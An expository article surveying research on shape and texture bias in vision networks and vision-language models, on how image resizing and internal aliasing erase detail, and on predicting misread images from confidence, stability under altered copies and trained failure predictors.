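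A texture can repeat at any scale. In a close-up of a zebra, the striped texture may repeat every 40 pixels, which is a low frequency of 0.025 cycles per pixel, or one twentieth of the Nyquist limit. The sharp outline of a black cat against snow is shape, but like any hard edge it contains high frequencies.

Blurring a picture weakens both fine textures and sharp outlines but leaves coarse textures almost untouched. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet followed shape much more often than the ordinary ResNet-50 but coped worse with blur. On out-of-focus pictures, its error score was 88.8, compared with 74.7 for the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain a lot of high-frequency detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

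Tests that add or remove frequency bands, such as critical-band masking, do not measure texture bias. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues made 1,200 images that combine the low frequencies of one object with the high frequencies of another. When InternVL-Chat 1.1, a vision-language model, named one of the two objects, it chose the low-frequency one only 34.5 per cent of the time. Yet on ordinary cue-conflict images, it followed shape more often than texture. A model can therefore favour both shape and high frequencies.

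### Shape and texture in vision-language models

Gavrikov and colleagues showed the cue-conflict images to a range of VLMs and asked them to pick one of the 16 categories. Shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 per cent, well above the ResNet-50's 22 per cent but far below people's 96. CLIP ViT-L/14, a common image encoder in these models, scored about 60 per cent on its own. When the models wrote short captions instead, the average shape bias was 63.9 per cent, compared with 61.6 for multiple choice.

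Both the encoder and the language model affect the result. Some VLMs had a shape bias up to 9.5 percentage points lower than their encoder's, and others up to 7.4 points higher. In the three models whose probabilities the researchers could examine, nearly all the confidence went to a single answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture labels were the two most probable answers for only 17.7 per cent of the images. A model with a shape bias of 60 per cent therefore relies on one cue for most images and almost disregards the other, rather than weighing both and slightly favouring shape.

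Prompts can partly shift the balance between shape and texture. Asking a model to identify the texture usually had more effect than asking for the shape, which often gave about the same result as a neutral question. The researchers also had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the shape bias each one produced as feedback. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, these prompts produced shape biases from 49 to 72 per cent, with little change in accuracy. The researchers used the same images to find and test the prompts, so the range may be narrower on new pictures. When they ran the search on pictures with conflicting frequencies, the model's share of low-frequency answers ranged only from 32.9 to 38.6 per cent.

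People can't fully switch cues on request either. When Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape and choose the texture, their shape bias fell only to about 70 per cent.

A VLM that prefers shape may still compare shapes inaccurately. Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed models one shape and asked which of three others was identical. The shapes came from random regions of photographs and often resembled no familiar object. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 97 per cent of the time when only the colours changed. When the matching shape was rotated and both shape and background had new textures, its accuracy fell to 63 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. With outlines of familiar objects, it reached 79 per cent under the same changes. People got essentially all of them right.

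Eppel and colleagues used a similar test for textures, asking which picture showed the same surface on a different object. The leading models matched materials in realistic three-dimensional scenes almost as well as people did, but they did much worse on plain two-dimensional textures. One explanation is that a model can use texture to recognise familiar objects without being able to compare two unfamiliar textures. Simple networks trained only for these matching tasks did very well, so the pictures contained enough information to solve them.

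*SemVink* (2025) describes vision-language models that missed large figures hidden in a picture until someone shrank the picture. Shrinking it removes fine detail that may interfere with recognizing the figure, and also makes the figure cover fewer of the encoder's patches, so it is unclear which change helps.

All these VLM results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Models released in 2026 read grids and small objects much better, so they would probably score higher. Their shape bias is harder to guess, because a more capable model could recognise both the cat and the elephant skin and still have to choose one label.

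### When texture and colour are the right cues

Burgert and colleagues also applied their alterations to other kinds of images. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of five medical image datasets and five datasets of satellite and aerial photographs, and compared the results with those for everyday photographs.

In the medical datasets, removing colour usually reduced accuracy greatly, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Suppressing texture reduced accuracy moderately on tissue samples and blood cells but little on retinas and skin. Colour often indicates disease or the stain a laboratory applied, so a network that ignored it would lose useful evidence.

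Suppressing texture substantially reduced performance on every satellite and aerial dataset. Removing colour also reduced it noticeably, while disrupting local shape mattered less than it did for everyday photographs. Many of the classes, such as farmland and residential areas, are defined by a repeating pattern and have no characteristic outline. When the network had already been trained on ImageNet, the drop in performance from suppressing texture or colour shrank by up to 20 per cent, and the drop from disrupting shape grew by up to 7 per cent. The cues a network uses therefore depend on its earlier training as well as on the new pictures.

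Making a network rely more on shape can lower its accuracy when the classes differ in fine detail. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared an ordinary ResNeXt-50 with a version whose filters read points three positions apart, so each filter covers a wider area. They retrained only the last layer of each network for the new task. The wider filters raised accuracy on sketches from 54.5 to 57.6 per cent but lowered it on dog breeds from 71.5 to 45.0 per cent.

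A preference for shape may explain only part of the loss on dog breeds. A filter that reads every third position responds the same way to a uniform area and to stripes that repeat every three positions, if the points it reads have the same average in both. The wider filters may therefore have confused fine patterns that the ordinary ones could tell apart.

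## Predicting which images will be misread

Many of the weaknesses described so far are measured as averages. A Fourier heat map records what share of photographs a network mislabels after someone adds a certain wave. A dominant frequency map shows that a network can recognise a class from a few frequencies, and the D = kP rule gives the cell sizes at which a vision-language model miscounts more often. None of these shows which individual pictures a model will misread. If a model misreads 40 of every 100 pictures with a certain pattern, the best prediction someone can make from that figure alone is that the model will read every picture correctly, which will be wrong for 40 of them.

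To predict whether a model will misread a particular image, researchers need a score that is usually higher for misread images than for correctly read ones. They often evaluate such a score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen misread image scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly read one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The baseline for any new score is the model's own confidence, the probability it assigns to its top answer, which takes no extra computation.

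Some prediction methods need only the preprocessing settings. Others need the feature maps inside the network, or the model's outputs for several versions of the image.

### Details that resizing erases

Each pixel of a shrunken picture is a weighted sum of original pixels, so some changes to the original cancel out. Suppose a program halves a picture's width by averaging neighbouring columns, and two neighbours both have the value 100. If we add 40 to the left column and subtract 40 from the right one, they become 140 and 60, but their average is still 100. A person can see a light line beside a dark one at full size, but neither line appears in the small picture.

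With a resized row written as d = L s, a change v disappears whenever L v = 0, because

L(s + v) = L s + L v = L s.

Such changes exist for any program that produces fewer pixels than it reads, because there are fewer sums to satisfy than pixels to adjust. For an ordinary image file, the changes must also be whole numbers and keep every pixel between 0 and 255.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, present AliasForge, a program that searches for such changes using the resizing software's exact integer arithmetic. When bicubic resizing halves a row, each new pixel combines eight old ones with the weights −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9 and −3, divided by 256. The mildest pattern that cancels is 1, −3, 3, −1. In the middle of the window it contributes

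29 × 1 + 111 × (−3) + 111 × 3 + 29 × (−1) = 0.

The window moves two pixels at a time, and the pattern also cancels at all the window's other positions. Multiplying the pattern by 20 makes it change some columns by 60 brightness levels, which is easy to see.

The researchers used it to draw bands across pictures, two bands on one copy and three on the other. The statement "there are two bands" is then true of one picture and false of the other, but after resizing the two are identical in every value. If a model accepts the statement with probability p, it is right with probability p on the first picture and 1 − p on the second, so its accuracy on the pair is

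(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2.

When two different images become identical after resizing, a model cannot tell them apart by reasoning longer, processing the same resized picture again or taking a vote among many answers. This applies only if the resized images match exactly, because some model could in principle distinguish inputs that differ in even one value.

The researchers built 45 pairs for three models, and all of them matched exactly, while none of 147 control pairs did. They could compare the models' internal scores for 18 pairs, and the difference was zero.

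This is the reverse of an image-scaling attack, in which the small picture shows something that people miss at full size. A defence against such attacks may not help here, because area resizing, which makes them conspicuous, also erases the +40 and −40 columns.

### An audit of resizing settings

AliasForge needs only the resizing method and the two picture sizes, so it can assess a system without running the vision-language model. Cakiroglu and colleagues audited 20 bicubic settings from published models. The program could build matching pairs for the 17 that shrink the picture by a whole-number factor. The other three shrink it by a factor of 1.5 or 2.5, and the program's construction provably cannot work for them. At a factor of 1.5, a pattern that cancels would have to change some pixel by more than five billion brightness levels.

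The researchers also compared resizing methods. For each method, the table gives the largest single change, in brightness levels, in the mildest erased pattern they found. "None" means they ruled out a pattern of the kind AliasForge builds.

| Method | Shrink by 1.5 | By 2 | By 3 | By 4 | By 6 | By 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area (box) | no result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | none | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
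| Bicubic | none | 3 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Lanczos | none | none | none | unresolved | 35 | 16 |

No method avoids the problem at every size. The exclusions cover only patterns that cancel exactly on any background. Because the software rounds its results to whole numbers, two particular pictures can become identical even when the difference between them does not quite cancel.

The 17 out of 20 doesn't measure the share of deployed systems that lose important detail, because four of the settings use picture sizes that differ from the model's normal handling, and some systems shrink a picture only if it exceeds a size limit. None of the 200 benchmark pictures the researchers examined had an original size that would shrink by a whole-number factor. After the researchers resized these pictures to a suitable size, 48 could hold the pattern without pushing any pixel past black or white, and the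 marks were clearly legible in only 8.

The method therefore works for constructed pictures and for checking a system before use. It can show that a certain detail cannot reach the model, but this causes an error only if the picture contains that detail and the question depends on it. Cakiroglu and colleagues did not measure how many ordinary errors arise this way.

### Can the resized picture show when more effort would help?

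If a program could tell from the resized picture that a needed detail was missing, it could request an enlarged crop instead of letting the model reason for longer. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested this idea on 1,280 ordinary items, each with a picture, a question and one step of a proposed solution. Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged whether the step was correct. The system could then accept that judgement, tell the model to look again at the relevant region, have it reason several more times, or send it an enlarged crop of the picture's centre.

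Choosing the best option for each item with hindsight would have raised the average probability of a correct judgement by 5.8 percentage points over always accepting the first one. Choosing by a score that estimated from the resized picture whether the step was correct raised it by only 0.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.7 to 0.9). Choosing by the model's own confidence changed it by −0.1 points.

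Another way of using the scores produced gains of 1.5 to 2.1 points, but replacing the scores with random numbers produced a gain of 1.8 points, because the procedure chose the extra action partly by looking at measured results. The researchers also trained six selectors directly on the measured benefits, using the image encoder's output, and these changed the result by between −0.3 and 0.3 points. Six more selectors also took the question and the proposed step as input. The best of these gained 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant after correction for testing six selectors.

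Therefore, none of the tested scores that depended only on the model's image input were useful for deciding when to use more computation. This decision differs from predicting errors, because more computation is not worthwhile if no available action can fix the error. The choice of crop may also have limited the benefit. The central crop lowered the average by 2.1 points, whereas the best of ten crops, chosen with hindsight, raised it by 3.5.

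### Aliasing inside a classifier

The amount of aliasing inside the network may also predict which images will be misread, but measuring it requires access to the network's feature maps. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) measured it at seven points where a 34-layer ResNet downsamples its maps.

At a stride of 2, four frequencies of the larger map fold onto each frequency of the smaller one. The smaller map can represent one of the four, but the other three are too high. Ribeiro and Schön counted a contribution as significant if it exceeded a tenth of the strongest component in the smaller map. They called a component aliased if its only significant contribution came from one of the three frequencies that were too high, and tangled if it had several significant contributions. Tangling does more harm, because a later layer would have to separate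 the mixture to recover any of its parts.

Across the ImageNet test pictures, about half of the components were aliased or tangled, mostly tangled. The proportions were almost identical for correctly and incorrectly labelled pictures, so the amount of aliasing is nearly useless for predicting which labels will be wrong. Adversarial perturbations caused many more errors but increased aliasing only slightly.

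In the paper's test with single waves, a 20-layer ResNet identified the waves' frequencies correctly 99.2 per cent of the time, even though more than half of its components were aliased. Redundancy between its channels apparently made this accuracy possible.

### Aliasing near the outlines of objects

*When Semantic Segmentation Meets Frequency Aliasing* reports a clearer relation for networks that assign a class to every pixel. Chen, Gu and Fu, who wrote the paper, define an aliasing score as

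aliasing score = strength above the Nyquist limit / total strength,

where "strength" means the squared strengths of the waves in a feature map just before it is downsampled.

They also adjust the limit to account for parallel channels. If a layer reads several neighbouring positions and produces more channels than it receives, it can keep more detail than its stride suggests. Their equivalent sampling rate is

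min(K, √(C_out / C_in)) / stride,

where K is the filter's width and C_in and C_out are the numbers of channels before and after. For a filter three positions wide with a stride of 2 that doubles the channels, this gives √2/2, or about 0.71 samples per position. The Nyquist limit is half of that, about 0.35 cycles per position, compared with 0.25 if one counts only the stride.

The researchers focused on pixels near object outlines, where most errors occur, and distinguished three kinds of mistake. A false response is a predicted outline where no real one exists. A merging mistake is a missing outline, which can join two objects together. A displacement is an outline slightly out of place.

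In a ResNet, a Swin transformer and a ConvNeXt, pixels with higher aliasing scores tended to have larger errors. Displacements were concentrated where the score was high, while false responses and merging mistakes were more common at relatively low scores. Chen and colleagues found that their score separated these three kinds of mistake more consistently than the network's confidence did. That could help someone decide how to correct a mistake, but telling kinds of mistake apart is different from detecting them.

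The relation may not be causal. The table shows the results of blurring the feature maps before downsampling in a network tested on street photographs. All figures are percentages, and the overall score is the mean overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Blur width | Aliasing score | Overall score | False responses | Merging mistakes | Displacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 78.1 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 26.9 |
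| 3 | 0.27 | 78.8 | 26.6 | 24.7 | 26.5 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 78.7 | 26.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 78.2 | 27.1 | 25.3 | 27.2 |

The narrowest blur removed 97 per cent of the measured aliasing but only about 2 per cent of each kind of mistake. Aliasing evidently causes some of these errors, but most have other causes. Thin poles, spokes and intricate outlines contain many high frequencies and would be hard to trace precisely even with perfect sampling. This may explain much of the correlation.

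The aliasing score can also fall as errors increase. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the photographs, the overall score dropped from 78.1 to 54.1 per cent. The aliasing score rose from 5.4 to 6.4 per cent at the first of three downsampling steps but fell from 11.5 to 10.3 per cent at the second. They explain that the early damage left little high-frequency detail in the later maps. A low aliasing score deep in the network can therefore mean that the network has already lost the object.

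### Does the task or the measure explain the difference?

Position matters more for outlining objects than for classifying images. If aliasing moves the edge of a car by two pixels, a classifier that averages its feature maps can still label the image "car", but a network that outlines the car makes a displacement error. This fits the finding that displacements were the mistakes most closely tied to high aliasing scores.

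The studies also measured aliasing differently. Ribeiro and Schön counted components over a whole feature map, giving a barely significant wave the same weight as a dominant one, so severe aliasing in one important corner could go unnoticed. They also set the limit by the stride alone, so they counted as aliased some detail that the extra channels may have preserved. Chen and colleagues weighted frequencies by strength and compared regions within pictures, which let them link a local measurement to a local error.

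Separating the explanations would require applying both measures to the same network on both tasks. Until then, the blur experiment suggests that the task matters a good deal. Nearly eliminating aliasing corrected few errors, even with the refined measure and in a task where position is essential. A whole-image label depends less on exact positions, so aliasing probably predicts labeling errors even less well.

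For now, an aliasing score is most useful for finding outlines that a network may have misplaced slightly. There is no good evidence that it can predict which photographs a classifier will mislabel.

### Comparing the answers to altered copies

One way to predict a misreading without access to the network's interior is to alter the image harmlessly and check whether the model's answer changes. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) proposed that a prediction is more likely to be correct if it stays stable under changes that occur naturally in photography. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) developed the idea in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* and measured how well it detects errors.

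Their basic method compares the probabilities that a classifier gives to a picture with those it gives to a mirrored copy. If p_c is the original probability of class c and q_c is the probability for the copy, the disagreement is

D = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, is zero if the probabilities are identical. With two classes, a change from 90 and 10 per cent to 80 and 20 per cent gives D = 0.04, while a change to 30 and 70 per cent gives 0.79. The method flags the picture as a likely error if D exceeds a chosen threshold.

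Bahat and colleagues also trained a small network to detect errors from the classifier's scores for the original image and several altered copies, including one mirrored, one grey, one slightly blurred and others with changed brightness or contrast. The table compares the AUROC of both methods with that of the classifier's confidence. STL-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Pictures | Confidence | Disagreement with mirrored copy | Trained detector |
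|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.875 |

Plain disagreement predicted ordinary errors barely better than confidence did, and slightly worse on versions of the first two networks that had also been trained on adversarial perturbations. The trained detector was better in every case, but it had learned from labelled examples of the classifier's mistakes, so the altered copies may explain only part of the improvement.

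The classifiers had often trained on mirrored pictures. Bahat and colleagues found that such training made no meaningful difference to how well the method worked on CIFAR-10, though it might seem to make the test pointless. Azulay and Weiss's networks likewise remained unstable after training on shifted crops.

### Adversarial errors are easier to detect

An adversarial perturbation depends on exact pixel values and positions, so mirroring or enlarging the picture often makes it fail. When the attacker did not know about the detector, the disagreement score reached an AUROC of 0.966 on ImageNet with a mirrored copy and 0.964 with a copy enlarged by 5 per cent. The model's confidence is a poor guide to these errors because an attacker can aim for a confident mistake. On CIFAR-10, such attacks reduced the AUROC of confidence to around 0.5 or below.

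An attacker who knows about the detector can search for a perturbation that fools the classifier on both copies. When Bahat and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of correctly labelled pictures, such attackers got past the basic mirror test every time, with changes that were still hard to see. The researchers then concentrated the comparison on the few most likely classes, which reduced the attackers' success to 53 per cent. The pictures that still got through needed about ten times as much distortion as an ordinary attack, enough for a person to notice. With a half-pixel shift instead of mirroring, the same defence stopped only 16 per cent of the attacks.

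The kind of alteration also matters for sampling errors. In the earlier example, averaging pairs of columns replaced the values 140 and 60 with 100. Mirroring a picture with an even number of columns keeps these two columns paired, so their average is still 100 and the two answers would agree. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel before resizing pairs each column with a neighbour whose value is 100, so the averages become 120 and 80. A small shift can therefore restore a trace of the lost detail, although the model may not use it.

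### Unstable answers from vision-language models

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested whether the same idea works for vision-language models. They made 27 altered versions of each picture and checked whether a model's answer changed. The alterations included cyclic sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels, padding or cropping by up to 16 pixels, shrinking to 90 per cent, rotating by 30 degrees and printing a short text over the picture.

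For each kind of alteration, the table gives the percentage of items for which at least one alteration of that kind changed the model's answer. The questions came from NaturalBench, a set of seemingly simple questions about photographs that models often get wrong. The results for the two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, come from a smaller sample.

| Alteration | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
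|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 17 | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Padding or cropping | 17 | 14 | 18 | 17 |
| Shrinking | 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Rotation | 17 | 21 | 15 | 16 |
| Printed text | 25 | 12 | 92 | 41 |

Comparing a picture with just one shifted copy would miss most of the items on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives unstable answers. A single shift changed the model's answer only about 6 per cent of the time, but 17 per cent of the items had an answer that changed under at least one shift.

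Stability also depended on the type of question. In another set, shifting the picture changed the answer to 31 per cent of questions about counting or reading text, compared with about 15 per cent of those about visual reasoning or the overall scene. These are also averages, but they suggest that checking an altered copy is most worthwhile when the question involves counting or reading text.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7 per cent of the NaturalBench questions correctly. On the 71 per cent of items where its answer stayed the same under every visual alteration, it was right 88 per cent of the time. It follows that the other 29 per cent of items contain about 60 per cent of the model's errors, but also about a fifth of its correct answers. Only 44 per cent of these unstable answers are wrong, so instability is useful for deciding which answers a person should check, but too unreliable for rejecting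 answers automatically.

### Stability compared with the model's confidence

The model's own confidence provides much of the same information. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, visual stability and confidence had a correlation of 0.76, so someone who can read the model's probabilities may gain little from running it 27 more times.

Stability was more useful for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial model whose confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded which items were stable in smaller open models and used this to train a simple classifier to predict whether Gemini would answer them correctly. When they set the threshold so that 92 per cent of the selected answers were right, the classifier identified 40 per cent of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21 per cent using Gemini's own confidence at the same precision.

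The comparison favours the stability method because the researchers had trained it on labelled answers to questions from the same collection. Gemini was already right 82 per cent of the time, so 92 per cent is a modest improvement. The prediction worked without altering any of Gemini's pictures, which suggests that the smaller models helped identify items that are difficult in general. This result does not show how Gemini's own patches or resizing would affect a particular picture.

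Both commercial models are well behind 2026 models. Newer models may be more stable, so fewer of their errors might come with a change of answer, and the detection rates would need to be measured again.

A model can give the same answer for a damaged picture as for the original but assign that answer a lower probability, so comparing only the final answers can miss the effect of the damage. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, which tested 13 models on pictures with 19 kinds of damage. Mild damage could even raise accuracy by changing wrong answers to correct ones, while making the probabilities a worse guide to which answers were right. When the answers for the original and the damaged copy differ, the original's answer is therefore not necessarily the better one.

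### Predictors trained on past mistakes

Researchers have also trained programs to predict a model's failures from its internal representation of a single picture, without altered copies of it. *ViLU* (2025) does this for CLIP, using captions as the possible labels. The paper compares several predictors with MCM, which measures CLIP's confidence in its best match.

On 13 labelled image datasets, trained predictors generally detected errors better than the model's confidence did. But when the candidate answers were varied captions instead of a fixed list of classes, LVU, an earlier trained predictor, did worse than confidence. According to *ViLU*, this is because a predictor needs to consider the possible answers as well as the picture. A photograph of a husky is easy to label if the alternatives are "car" and "tree" but hard if one of them is "wolf", so a score based on the picture alone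 cannot be right in both cases.

*FailSAE* (2026) gives the predictor the harder task of deciding whether CLIP-style labelling will be correct and, if not, whether the error involves a familiar kind of picture, an unfamiliar kind or an adversarial perturbation. Knowing the kind of error could help in choosing a remedy, since an unfamiliar picture may call for more training examples and an adversarial one for a security check. Errors caused by coarse sampling have no category of their own, so a picture spoiled by resizing would have to go into one of the existing categories.

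### Errors that stay the same

A model can make the same mistake on every shifted or mirrored copy of an image. If a network classifies a cat-shaped picture by its elephant-skin texture, it will probably label the copies "elephant" too, because they have the same texture. The same applies to a zebra-print shirt. Disagreement between the labels is better for detecting errors that depend on exact pixel positions, such as adversarial ones, and pictures on which the model was close to choosing another answer.

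Altering the suspected cue, such as by smoothing the texture, may reveal more, but it can also remove good evidence, such as the stripes of a real zebra.

In tests of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 40 per cent of the model's errors were on items where its answer stayed the same under every visual alteration. Rosenfeld and colleagues also reworded the questions and translated them into other languages. The model's answer stayed the same under all of these changes for 43 per cent of the items, and 9 per cent of those answers were wrong.
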